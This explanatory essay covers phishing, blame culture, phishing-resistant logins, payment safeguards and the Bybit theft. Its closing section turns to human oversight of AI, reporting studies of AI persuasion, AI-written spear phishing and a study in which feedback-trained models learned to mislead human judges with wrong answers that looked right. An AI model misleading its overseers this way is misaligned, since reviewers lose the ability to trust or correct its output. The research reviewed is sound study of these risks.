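In *Moving from a “Human-as-Problem” to a “Human-as-Solution” Cybersecurity Mindset*, Zimmermann and Renaud (2019) listed 18 problems drawn from the security strategies of five governments, reports from five security companies, and statements by hackers. They concluded that almost all of these problems stemmed from people. Organisations that see people as the problem try to keep them out of the process, train them, or constrain them with rules.

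Zimmermann and Renaud's evidence that officials and vendors mostly blame users is weaker than it looks. A lack of awareness or skill came up in ten of the eleven sets of material, but software flaws came up in nine. They count the flaws as a human problem too, because developers cause or overlook them, but by that standard almost any computer failure is a human problem. They also read only the forewords and summaries of the government strategies. Their analysis does show that officials and vendors talk a great deal about people.

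Zimmermann and Renaud propose an alternative that assumes most employees mean well. They say firms should involve staff in designing security measures, study what people do right as well as what they do wrong, and let them report near misses safely. As an illustration, they invent a company whose customers' login details leak through an infected computer. The computer belongs to a security team member who used his own USB stick to take work home.

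In one version of the story, the company records a disciplinary offence and disables every USB port. In the other, it interviews staff in confidence and learns that many carry data home because they have to deal with problems after hours and most have no secure way to connect remotely. The company then gives them a secure connection. Disabling the ports would have left them with the same after-hours work and no approved way to do it.

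The story shows how blaming one person can hide a cause that affects everyone, but it is fiction. Zimmermann and Renaud acknowledge that someone still has to develop and test the measures, and that giving employees more freedom might help the few who mean harm.

A later article, *Human-Centered Cybersecurity Revisited*, sorts the options into constraining people, considering them and enabling them. A filter that removes phishing messages is a constraint, while making a login easier to use is a way of considering people. Enabling them means treating staff as partners, for example by finding out why some people notice and report an attack. The article accepts that constraints are sometimes necessary and argues that usable design hasn't been enough to stop attackers. But asking employees to watch for attacks gives them back part of the burden that Adams and Sasse had wanted designers to take.

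### Does blame stop people from reporting?

Punishment is common. CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, found that 42% of organisations had issued disciplinary warnings for security breaches.

Suppose ten employees click on a real phishing message and half of them tell the IT department. Five compromised accounts remain unknown. The firm then starts to discipline people who click. Next time only eight click, but only 30% of them report it, which leaves 5.6 unknown accounts on average. With eight clicks, discipline reduces the number of unknown accounts only if more than 37.5% of those who click still report it. The chance that nobody reports also rises, from about 0.1% to almost 6% if people decide independently, and the firm then loses the chance to use a single report to find the other victims.

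These numbers are invented, and fear may not reduce reporting that much, or at all, though many experts believe it does reduce it. *Cyber Security Behaviour In Organisations* warns that reprimands may leave people too afraid of the consequences to report. In the research it cites, most employees who learned they had fallen for a simulated message felt shocked or surprised, and some were angry with themselves, before anyone had punished them.

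There is little direct evidence that simulated phishing leads to blame or that blame reduces reporting. CREST reviewed these claims and noted that some had "not been directly tested". After two studies of its own, CREST recommended brief training on the spot, which it found could reduce susceptibility without harming people's mood, productivity or sense of fairness. It also warned that punishment could have unintended consequences.

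*Shame in cyber security* (2021) studied people who had caused real incidents. They often felt guilt and shame, which their employers' responses either eased or worsened. Where the response worsened these feelings, the damage to people's wellbeing and working relationships lasted. This is a good reason to avoid harsh responses, but the finding is about how people felt afterwards, not whether they reported the next incident.

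Safety research offers indirect support. In the 1930s, investigators of industrial accidents blamed 88% of them on unsafe acts by workers, which by coincidence is also Kroll's figure for data breaches. Later researchers studied air traffic control and nuclear aircraft carriers, which had few accidents for such complicated operations. Zimmermann and Renaud write that staff there could report errors without fear. But these organisations also had backup systems and gave staff the freedom to react when conditions changed, so nobody can say how much the absence of blame contributed to their record.

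Colleagues may be more forgiving than employees fear. In *Finding Grace in Responses to Adverse Cybersecurity Incidents*, Dupuis, Searle and Renaud (2024) gave 60 people two stories about an employee whose mistake harmed a co-worker. Participants mostly blamed the circumstances and favoured forgiveness when the mistake involved cybersecurity, but often blamed the employee and wanted punishment when it did not. Because the study used only one story of each kind, the difference may come from other details in the stories. People may also be less forgiving when they lose their own files.

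The Swiss trial by Lain and colleagues provides a little evidence that threats help, though the warning may have worked only as a reminder. So it remains plausible that blame suppresses reporting, and the likely harm is serious enough to act on, but the effect isn't established and its size is unknown.

### Who should bear the cost?

The attacker is at fault, but attackers are often abroad and seldom pay for the damage. Someone else has to bear the loss and work to prevent the next attack.

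A common principle in the economics of law is to put liability on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. Maria is a poor candidate because she can't change the login system. She also couldn't pay for a $500,000 breach, so making her liable would frighten her without covering the loss. Her firm can do more, but the supplier can often fix a problem most cheaply. If a supplier with 10,000 customers could remove a weakness for $1 million, the cost would be $100 per customer, whereas the minute of daily checking in the earlier example cost a single firm about $12,500 a year. But the supplier has little reason to spend the million unless customers insist on it or the law makes the supplier liable.

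Governments have often left individuals to look after their own security. Renaud (2021), in *Envisaging the role of Uncertainty in Acceptance of Cyber De-responsibilization*, argues that this works in other areas but doesn't seem to work for security, because many people can't take on the task. She suggests that governments may have to take over some of it, though people would have to be willing to accept the help.

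The NCSC puts the responsibility for workplace phishing on the employer. According to Infosecurity Magazine, one of its technical directors wrote that organisations must protect their users and that spotting phishing messages is not the user's job. NCSC's *Phishing attacks* guidance still includes training, but only as part of one of four layers of defence. It tells employers not to reprimand staff who struggle to recognise phishing, and to offer extra support to the most likely targets. It also suggests counting how many people report a test message as well as how many click, because a firm that seems to value having no problems encourages people to keep quiet about them. One alternative it offers to simulated phishing is a friendly competition in which employees write their own phishing messages.

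NCSC's *Cyber security culture principles* (June 2025) has since set out what the agency expects of workplaces more generally. Under one of the six principles, people should be able to report problems "without fear of any negative repercussions" (NCSC, *The cyber security culture iceberg diagram*). Computer Weekly reports that investigations should aim at learning and that employers should never punish innocent mistakes.

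Some mistakes are not innocent. NHS England recommends a "just culture", in which people answer for incidents they cause deliberately or through negligence or recklessness, but not for honest mistakes. Maria made an honest mistake, while the administrator who turned off an irritating safeguard was reckless. An employee who has clicked on five simulated messages in a row is harder to place, because her click record alone won't show whether she is careless or handles more email from strangers than anyone else in the building.

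## Which security designs hold when someone has been deceived?

Some login methods protect Maria's account even after a fake page has convinced her, because she has nothing to type that an attacker could use. Nothing that strong exists for payments and other decisions that need a person's judgement. For these decisions, a firm has to limit the harm one deceived employee can do alone, or make sure somebody has time to stop or undo the mistake.

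### How a login can resist phishing

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) cover logins to US government systems. NIST calls a login method phishing-resistant if it keeps an impostor from getting anything usable "without relying on the vigilance of the claimant", the person logging in. The method must therefore work no matter how that person ended up on the fake site.

Passwords don't protect someone who has been deceived, because people know their passwords and can type them into a fake page. One-time codes, which arrive by text message or appear in an app, have the same weakness. An attacker can use a fake page to collect the code and pass it to the real site within seconds, before it expires. For this reason, NIST doesn't count any method in which people type a code by hand as phishing-resistant.

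Security keys and passkeys can hold even when someone has been deceived. A security key is a small device that plugs into a computer, and a passkey is the same kind of credential, often stored on a phone or laptop. Both use a pair of linked numbers called keys. The device signs messages with the private key, and anyone with the public key can check a signature but can't produce one.

W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026), the web standard for these logins, has two stages. Maria registers her device once:

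1. She logs in to her firm's real site and chooses to add a key.
2. Her device creates a key pair for that site's domain and no other. It keeps the private key and gives the site the public one.

Each later login then works like this:

1. The site sends a long random number, which is different every time.
2. The browser passes the request to the device and reports which domain it is actually visiting.
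3. Maria approves the login, for example by touching the key.
4. The device looks for a key pair that belongs to the reported domain. If it finds one, it signs a message that covers the random number and the domain.
5. The site checks the signature, the number and the domain before letting her in.

Suppose Maria opens a perfect copy of the login page on a domain that differs from the real one by a single letter. The browser reports the fake domain to the device, which has no key pair for it, so the attacker gets no signature. Maria can't help him even if she wants to, because she doesn't know the private key and can't make the device use it on another domain. If a faulty device signed anyway, the real site would find the wrong domain in the message and reject it. An old signature wouldn't work either, because the random number has changed.

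Herley's users had to learn to read web addresses, and attackers kept finding addresses that fooled people who had learned. Here the software checks whether the two domains match exactly, so a near match fails just as a completely different name would.

### What happened when people were fooled

In July 2022 an attacker texted at least 76 employees of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, in less than a minute. The messages linked to a copy of the company's login page, on a domain registered less than 40 minutes earlier. Cloudflare (2022) reports that three employees entered their passwords. The page sent these to the attacker immediately and was built to collect one-time codes as well, but Cloudflare had given every employee a security key instead of using codes. The attacker tried the stolen passwords but could not log in without the keys.

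Employees also reported the messages quickly, the first within about a minute, and the security team had blocked the domain on company devices two minutes later. Three people still gave away their passwords. Reporting helped Cloudflare find them and reset their accounts, but it was the keys that kept the attacker out.

Around the same time, a very similar attack succeeded against another technology company, Twilio. The comparison supports Cloudflare's account, though the two companies may have differed in other ways, and Cloudflare sells several of the security products it praises in its post.

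Google has reported a similar result on a larger scale. In early 2017 it began requiring staff to use security keys instead of one-time codes from an app. In July 2018 the company told KrebsOnSecurity (2018) that there had been "no reported or confirmed account takeovers" since the change among its more than 85,000 employees. If one employee in a thousand had typed a password into a fake page during that time, 85 passwords would have leaked. But Google did not say how many takeovers it had before the change, so the size of the improvement is unknown. The count would also miss any takeover that nobody noticed.

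In *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover*, Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues (2019) examined more than 350,000 attempts, mostly by automated programs, to break into ordinary Google users' accounts. They recorded how often each extra login check stopped the attacker.

| Extra check | Phishing attacks stopped | Targeted attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Place of last login | 10% | too few cases |
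| Code from an app | 94% | too few cases |
| Code by text message | 96% | 76% |
| Yes-or-no prompt on a phone | 99% | 90% |
| Security key | 100% | both of 2 |

The prompt may have worked better than the text message because it showed the location and device type of the login attempt, but the owner still had to notice if something was odd. The targeted attackers included criminals who, according to Google's *New research* (2019), charged around $750 to break into one account and might keep trying for more than a month.

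The 100% figure for security keys is weaker evidence than it looks, because its margin of error of 28 percentage points implies a sample of only about a dozen phishing attempts. Even if keys failed to stop one attempt in five, they would still stop twelve in a row about 7% of the time. The way security keys work is a better reason to trust them, and the experience of Google's staff and Cloudflare is consistent with how they work.

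The figures for codes may also overstate how well codes work today. The study counted the check as successful when an attacker gave up, and many attackers in 2018 skipped or abandoned the request for a code. Cloudflare's attacker had built a page to forward codes automatically. More effort of this kind makes codes less effective, but it does not make a device sign for the wrong domain.

### How many people have this protection?

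Passkeys are now common. The FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry body that promotes them, estimates that 5 billion are in use. In its survey of 11,000 consumers in ten countries, 75% had set up at least one, but only 49% used them regularly when they could. In a parallel survey of organisations with at least 500 employees, 68% had introduced passkeys for staff logins or were doing so, but 57% still relied mainly on methods that attackers can phish. The alliance has an interest in presenting adoption as high, which makes the 57% more believable.

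Government rules also favour phishing-resistant logins now. According to Morgan, writing for a company that sells login products, NIST sets three security levels. Systems at the middle level must offer a phishing-resistant option, and systems at the top level must require one, with a private key that can't be copied off the device. Many consumer passkeys don't meet the top standard because they sync between a person's devices through an online account. Syncing makes it easier to recover from losing a phone, but it also gives attackers a reason to target the online account.

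Offering a secure login method protects people much less than requiring it. If Maria's firm accepts either a passkey or a password with a code, an attacker can use the fake page to tell her that passkeys are temporarily unavailable and ask for her password and code. In Google's investigation, no one who used only security keys fell victim to targeted phishing, but that finding doesn't cover people who also used other methods. Google handles this problem in ordinary logins by choosing the strongest check that the account's owner should be able to pass, and someone who fails it can't pick an easier one.

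### Why attackers call the help desk

People lose phones and keys, so every organisation needs a way to let them back in. Suppose an attacker has a 20% chance of phishing Maria and a 10% chance of persuading the help desk that he is Maria. If he tries both, and the chances are independent, he has a 28% chance of getting in. Giving Maria a security key blocks the phishing and cuts his chance to 10%. All of the remaining risk is at the help desk, where Maria's caution makes no difference.

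In 2023, the group known as Scattered Spider got into the casino company MGM Resorts by phoning the help desk and getting the extra login check reset, according to NextgenID (2026), which sells identity checks. The incident cost the company more than $100 million. After attackers disrupted the British retailer Marks and Spencer in spring 2025, it halted online orders for weeks and expected to lose about £300 million in operating profit. Its chairman later told a parliamentary committee that the attackers had got in through a sophisticated impersonation involving a third party. He gave few details, so outsiders know less about how that deception worked than about the one at MGM.

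According to iProov (2026), another identity company, the FBI and CISA have documented attackers who pose as users or help desk staff to reset passwords and turn off extra login checks. It adds that a caller can now imitate an employee's voice, but may need only a good story and some leaked personal details. NIST no longer permits systems to identify people by voice.

Help desk agents are in a worse position than most phishing targets. Nearly all callers who say they are locked out really are, and the agent's job is to get them working again. Security questions do little to help the agent tell real callers from impostors. Doerfler and colleagues measured how often owners trying to recover their accounts answered such questions correctly, and how often phishers did, leaving out anyone who gave no answer.

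| Question | Owners correct | Phishers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Phone number on the account | 83% | 92% |
| Security question | 38% | 22% |
| Date the account was created | 34% | 30% |

Phishers knew the phone number more often than the owners did, probably because their fake pages had asked for it. A correct phone number is therefore very slight evidence of an attack, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.1. A correct answer to the security question lowers the odds of an attack by only about 40%, and a help desk that insisted on one would turn away most genuine owners. Both groups were answering on a website. A phone conversation might give an agent other clues, but it also gives the attacker more opportunity to persuade the agent.

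A better recovery process doesn't depend on how convincing the caller is. The agent can hang up and phone the number in the employee's personnel file, or have the employee's manager confirm the request in person. The firm can also delay the reset by a day and notify the employee's existing devices, so that the real employee has a chance to object. For an administrator's account, which can do far more damage, it might require a visit to the office.

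The simplest measure is to make account recovery rare. W3C advises sites to let people register several keys and encourage them to do so, because anyone who loses their only key may lose access for good. An employee with a spare key doesn't need to call anyone to get back in. Shamas, the FIDO Alliance's marketing chief, writes that organisations still want clear guidance on managing devices and recovery, which suggests that many have yet to work this out.

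### Attacks after the login

An attacker can also wait until Maria has logged in. The site then usually gives her browser a cookie, a small piece of data that the site accepts as proof that she has logged in. Malicious software on her computer can copy the cookie, and an attacker who puts it in his own browser may be able to get into her account without a password or a key, even though the login worked as designed.

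Cloudflare's attacker had prepared for something similar. After collecting passwords and codes, the fake page was set up to download a program that would have let him control the victim's computer remotely and work through a browser that was already logged in. None of the employees got that far, and Cloudflare says its security software would have blocked the installation.

Firms can make stolen sessions less useful by ending sessions sooner and by asking for the key again before a risky action, such as changing bank details. They can also end all of a person's sessions at once when someone reports a problem, as Cloudflare did for its three employees. Each measure limits the damage but leaves a thief some time to act.

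### Payments that a deceived person approves

Suppose a fraudster posing as a regular supplier emails Maria to say that the supplier's bank account has changed. She logs in with her security key and sends the next payment, $250,000, to the new account. No login method could have stopped this, because Maria made the payment herself.

Maria could have called the supplier first, on a number that her firm already had. The number in the email would be useless because the attacker supplied it, as with the barman's detector pen. Calling a known number is also easier than judging the email, because she doesn't have to notice anything suspicious as long as she calls every time. If the firm handles 200 such changes a year and each call takes five minutes, the calls cost about $500 at $30 an hour. They pay for themselves if they lower the yearly chance of this fraud by 0.2 percentage points.

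Calling back can also fail. An attacker might first ask the firm to update the supplier's phone number, wait a month, and then send the new bank details. He might also talk the phone company into transferring the supplier's number to him, a trick that Doerfler and colleagues mention as one possible way attackers get text message codes. And Maria may skip the call when she is busy. The firm can prevent this with software that holds the payment until a second employee has recorded the call.

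Delaying a payment gives people time to discover fraud. Suppose a firm makes 500 payments a year to new accounts and holds each for 24 hours, at a cost of $10 per payment in queries and late deliveries, or $5,000 a year. If there is a 4% chance each year of losing $250,000, the average annual loss without the delay is $10,000, so the delay is worth its cost only if someone catches the fraud during the wait at least half the time. The delay won't prevent the loss if nobody checks the payment during those 24 hours, so the firm should alert someone outside the original exchange, such as the supplier's usual contact.

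Payment limits reduce losses even if nobody notices the fraud quickly. If Maria can send no more than $20,000 a day to a new account and the firm discovers the fraud after three days, it loses at most $60,000. The limit also slows honest business, since a genuine payment of $250,000 would take 13 days unless somebody with more authority released it sooner.

Neither measure works for stolen data, because a firm can sometimes recall a payment but can't take back a copied customer list. It can limit the loss by restricting what each account can open. If the firm has 50,000 customers and Maria deals with 2,000 of them, restricting her account to those customers cuts what a thief can take through it by 96%. She will occasionally need a record outside her group and have to ask for it. If asking takes two days, she may borrow a colleague's password instead, a choice many of the employees in the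 BT interviews would have understood.

A firm can reverse damage to data if it keeps good copies. An employee tricked into deleting a shared folder does little harm if the system keeps deleted files for a month and the employee's account can't permanently erase them. Some thefts, however, are practically impossible to reverse, and delays and limits are most worthwhile for those.

### Fixed procedures for urgent moments

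Stajano and Wilson point out that armed forces already plan for the time pressure that hustlers exploit. Soldiers who challenge strangers at a checkpoint or receive an order to launch a nuclear missile follow a fixed procedure that makes them do the checks a person under pressure would skip. Stajano and Wilson suggest that designers look for other situations where an attacker could suddenly put someone under time pressure, and write a procedure for those too.

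If the shop in the staged scam had a rule that no goods leave until someone has phoned the police station, the jeweller would not have had to decide whether the two men looked like real officers. Such a rule also makes refusing less uncomfortable. A help desk agent who says "the system won't let me reset this until tomorrow" doesn't have to accuse the caller of lying.

A security procedure can fail if people are afraid to apply it to their superiors. Stajano and Wilson think the police and the military are especially open to social engineering because of their members' strong respect for rank, and they cite a case in which Mitnick posed as a policeman to get confidential records from a law enforcement agency. They conclude that an organisation that expects people to check orders must allow them to challenge authority, while one that expects unquestioning obedience must not hold them liable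 when they obey a fraudster.

This is sensible advice, but Stajano and Wilson did not test it. A written procedure also protects only against the situations its writers anticipated, and an attacker who learns the steps can prepare for them.

### Two approvers can make the same mistake

Dual control requires two people to approve an action before it happens, so a fraudster has to fool both. If each approver has a 30% chance of being fooled and their errors are independent, he succeeds 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, of the time.

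Their errors are rarely independent, though. Two approvers who read the same email, work for the same manager and face the same deadline tend to fall for the same things. Let *p* be the chance that each one is fooled, and let *r* be the correlation between their errors, where 0 means that one person's error tells us nothing about the other's and 1 means that they always err together. Then

P(both fooled) = *p*² + *r* · *p*(1 − *p*).

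The first term is the chance that both errors happen if they are independent. The second, the covariance, is how much more often they happen together than that.

| Correlation | Both fooled if *p* = 30% | Both fooled if *p* = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 0.25% |
| 0.2 | 13% | 1.2% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 2.6% |
| 0.8 | 26% | 4% |
| 1 | 30% | 5% |

With a correlation of 0.8, the second approver reduces a 30% risk only to about 26%, because once the first person has fallen for the fraud, the second has an 86% chance of doing the same. Even a weak correlation matters when approvers are careful. In the right-hand column, a correlation of 0.2 makes it almost five times as likely that both approvers will err as it would be if their errors were independent.

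Adding more approvers may not help much when they rely on the same evidence. Suppose each approver has a 30% chance of being fooled, and their errors have a correlation of 0.8. In one simple model of that correlation, all the approvers react identically 80% of the time and err independently the rest of the time. The chance of fooling all of them is then 24.5% with three approvers and still 24% with ten. If their errors were always independent, the chance of fooling all three would be 2.7%.

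Giving the approvers different evidence is more useful than training them. Suppose training lowers each person's chance of being fooled from 30% to 25%, a larger drop than we would expect from most of the trials. With a correlation of 0.8, the chance that both are fooled falls from 26% to 21%. If instead the second approver phones the supplier while the first reads the email, and this reduces the correlation to 0.2, the chance falls to 13% without any training.

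The second approver should also decide before learning what the first one thought. The herd principle suggests that people relax when a colleague has already accepted a request, and someone who knows another person is checking may check less carefully. The formula leaves this out because it holds *p* constant when a firm adds an approver.

### The Bybit theft

In February 2025, thieves stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, even though several people had to sign every transfer from the wallet. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea. The attackers had compromised a developer's computer at Safe, which supplied the wallet software, and used it to change the code on Safe's genuine website.

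When Bybit's signers made what they thought was a routine transfer, the website showed them the expected amount and destination. The transaction they actually signed replaced the program controlling the wallet and gave the thieves control. All the signers relied on the same falsified display, so if it fooled the first signer it would fool the others too, and the correlation in the formula was close to 1.

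Checking the domain would not have helped either, because the signers were on the right website. W3C similarly warns that malicious code running on the genuine site can cancel every guarantee the passkey standard offers.

The signers used separate hardware devices to sign, and these could have provided the independent evidence that dual control needs. But the devices showed the transaction in a technical form that was hard for a person to interpret. If one signer had used a different program, from a different supplier, to translate the transaction into plain language, it might have shown that this was no ordinary transfer. (The same difficulty arises when several people check an AI system's work by reading the same summary of it.)

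A delay or a limit might have saved most of the money, but only if it also applied to changes in the wallet's program. A daily limit written into that program would have disappeared when the thieves replaced the program. Maria's firm has a similar problem if the person who can send a large payment can also raise the payment limit.

### What the safeguards cost users

Security keys are cheap to buy. A basic one cost $20 in 2018, according to KrebsOnSecurity, so two for each of a firm's 100 employees would cost $4,000. Half an hour per person to set them up adds $1,500 at $30 an hour. If a breach would cost $500,000, the keys pay for themselves if they cut the chance of a breach by 1.1 percentage points. Old software that doesn't accept keys can make the total cost much higher.

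The harm from locking out legitimate users is harder to measure. In one of Google's experiments, 38% of users did not have their phone with them when they needed it to log in, and 34% could not remember their secondary email address. Google gives this as a reason for not requiring extra proof from everyone at every login. Among people who had chosen to use a second login step, 67% of requests for a security key succeeded, compared with 82% of requests for a text message code. Nearly everyone who tried to use the key succeeded, so the rest had given up or switched to another method, perhaps because they did not have the key with them.

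Most of these failures were temporary. Doerfler and colleagues found that over 97% of users who faced an extra check got into their accounts within a short time, compared with about 96% of those who needed only a password. But a locked-out nurse or a traveller with a stolen phone may not be able to wait, and a recovery process strict enough to stop an impostor will sometimes stop them too.

Dual control takes up a second person's time and produces more false alarms. If two approvers each wrongly reject 2% of genuine payments independently, together they hold up about 4%. More independent approvers are less likely to both trust a fraudulent payment, but they also disagree more often about genuine ones.

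People tolerate such delays much more readily for rare, large actions than for routine ones. If Maria's firm holds every payment for a day, managers will soon ask her for exceptions, and an attacker can then ask for one too. The firm would do better to hold only payments to new accounts and to set up the software so that Maria can't waive the delay.

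## How well does human judgement hold up when people oversee AI?

Suppose Maria's firm gives her an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks by itself. The agent reads suppliers' invoices, checks them against orders and prepares the payments, but no money moves until Maria clicks "approve". Her firm could use security keys and payment limits to reduce the harm from her earlier mistakes. Now it relies on her to catch the agent's mistakes, so if she misjudges a payment, the safeguard has failed.

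AI systems depend on human judgement at several stages. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, managers decide whether a system is safe enough to release, and users allow or refuse what agents propose to do. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberately monitoring an AI system, and intervening when necessary, to reduce its risks. It warns that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it.

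Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic, made an early version of the weakest-link claim for AI in *AGI Ruin* (2022), where he wrote that human operators are "fallible, breakable, and manipulable". He was particularly worried about systematic errors, which people repeat in the same direction, because a system trained on their ratings learns those errors. Asking more people helps only with random errors. If five raters each have an independent 30% chance of misjudging an answer, the majority is wrong about 16% of the time. If all the raters misjudge the same 30% of answers, the majority is wrong 30% of the time, no matter how many raters there are.

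### How persuasive is AI?

The largest experiments on AI persuasion tested political opinions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 AI models on 76,977 British adults. The models argued for positions on 707 issues, and participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. On average across versions of the experiment, a conversation moved people 9.4 points further towards the AI's position than a control group. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model and instructions would move people 15.9 points, or 26.5 points for those who initially disagreed. A month later, 36% to 42% of one model's effect remained.

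People may hold firmer views about candidates than about most of those issues. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment with more than 2,000 people on the US presidential election. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her in about six minutes. That was less than half the average shift in the British experiments.

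Researchers can only tell whether AI is more persuasive than skilled people if both use the same medium. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compared conversations with four AI models to a 30-to-60-second video of a human advocate, so the format could explain any difference. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), both sides typed. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

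| Persuader | Shift in agreement, in points |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | 13.9 |

(The AI figure comes from the first two studies. The canvassers took part in a third, where AI beat them by 5.9 points.)

The AI's lead seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people who answered again, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

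Participants could hardly tell when a persuader's claims were false, which is a more worrying result for anyone who has to judge an AI system's work. The share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Most of the models' claims in the 2025 experiments were accurate, but changes that made a model more persuasive tended to make it less accurate. One version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to argue with facts and evidence, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people, since telling a model to invent information did not make it more convincing.

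Unlike these participants, a manager deciding whether to release an AI system can run tests, ask colleagues and take a week over it. She probably also knows the subject better than they did, which helps a little. AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more. But if she relies on the system's own account of its work, she may face just as many plausible claims and have no better sense of which ones to check.

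### From opinions to actions

Changing someone's answer in a survey is different from getting them to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) invited participants to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation with AI made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign in one study and 19.7 in another.

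The models and instructions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation between the two effects and concluded that research on attitudes may be a poor guide to behaviour. Their warning is sensible, but the first study compared only 15 combinations of model and instructions, and its data are consistent with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5. They also found that AI changed opinions mainly among people who did not already support the cause, but increased signing mainly among people who did. A conversation may therefore sometimes get people to act on a view they already hold without changing that view.

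AI also did better than professionals at raising money. In the comparison with human persuaders, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with AI raised the average gift by 21 pence compared with a control conversation. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years raised it by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

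The actions in these studies were easy ones, such as signing a petition, and nobody broke a rule at work or risked an employer's money. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) comes closer to decisions at work, describing experiments in three countries on finance and health decisions with real stakes. Still, we can't infer from a rise of 12.8 points in petition signing how often an AI agent could talk Maria into approving a bad invoice. She would have rules to follow, records to compare and a reason to fear the consequences. Some phishing experiments do record what people do with messages at work, though they are less about persuasion.

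### AI-written phishing

Phishing works better when the message is tailored to the recipient, which is called spear phishing, but tailoring takes time. In *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could do the tailoring, using 101 people split into four groups. In the control group, 12% clicked, compared with 54% for messages by human experts, 54% for messages by AI alone and 56% for messages by AI with human help. AI did about as well as the experts, but if the groups were equal in size, each had only about 25 people, so the three higher figures have a margin of error of around 20 points.

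Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) reported a much larger experiment in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, which appeared at the USENIX Security conference in August 2026. They sent each of 7,741 people at a university one of four kinds of simulated phishing message.

| Message | Delivered | Clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, by AI | 1,735 | 3.7% |
| Generic, by people | 1,918 | 4.1% |
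| Personalised, by AI | 3,177 | 10.4% |
| Personalised, by people | 99 | 24.2% |

(The researchers give 10.0% for the personalised AI messages, because they divide those clicks by messages sent and the others by messages delivered.)

Czybik and colleagues conclude that personalisation by AI almost tripled the click rate. That probably overstates its effect, because the groups differed in who was in them. The personalised AI messages went to people about whom the researchers had found public information, while the generic messages also went to others, who clicked less. A fairer comparison takes people with similar amounts of public information:

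| Public information | Personalised, by AI | Generic, by AI | Generic, by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 12.7% | 7.6% | 3.3% |
| A moderate amount | 12.1% | 7.2% | 6.1% |
| A lot | 6.3% | 5.6% | 5.3% |

Personalisation still raised the click rate in every row, but never by more than about 70% compared with the generic AI messages. The rates for these smaller groups are less certain than the overall ones. Surprisingly, the people with the most public information about them were the hardest to fool.

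The experiment could also understate the danger. BIFOLD's *AI Goes Phishing*, an article from the lead researcher's institute, notes that the recipients had already received security training and knew about the study, and that the team used only simple AI models. Messages written by people did more than twice as well as the AI's, so better models could improve on these results. Each AI message cost about three cents, while writing 100 by hand took nearly 12 hours.

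As with training, a change in click rate from 4% to 10% matters little when an attacker writes to 100 people and needs only one click, because even at 4% he has a 98% chance of getting one. If he needs Maria in particular to click, the same change more than doubles his chance, though her security key would still protect her login.

In a survey reported in *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) showed 180 American workers AI-written phishing messages with four levels of detail about their own jobs. Each extra level raised the odds that a participant chose "open the link" by 28%, so the most detailed messages had about twice the odds of the least detailed ones. But details that were wrong or out of place made people suspicious, which may explain why personal details don't always help the attacker. Participants knew that every message was fake, so their answers show which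 messages seemed convincing, not what they would have done in a real inbox.

Personal details made much less difference in the political experiments, where giving a model information about the participant added less than one point to its effect. One likely reason is that a personal detail in a phishing message makes the lie about who sent it more believable, but a personal detail in an argument about taxes does little to support the conclusion.

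### Trusting the machine

Oversight can fail because people accept an AI system's output without enough checking, even if the system doesn't persuade or deceive them. This tendency is called automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate mammograms after seeing a rating that they believed came from an AI system. Some of the ratings shown were wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the rating shown was correct and 20% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%, so experience helped a lot, but even they made errors in more than half of the cases where the rating shown was wrong.

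It is often sensible to trust a machine that is usually right, for the same reasons it is sensible to trust most email. But an overseer adds something only when the machine is wrong, which is when a habit of trust does the most damage. Errors also become rarer as machines improve, and people tend to miss what they are looking for when it rarely appears.

Training an AI system on people's ratings can make its errors harder to see. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) trained small models with the kind of feedback that human raters give, then asked people to judge the models' answers within a few minutes. After the training, people accepted wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and 18 points on programming problems. The models had not become better at the tasks, and nobody had told them to mislead people.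 The training rewarded answers that looked right, whether or not they were.

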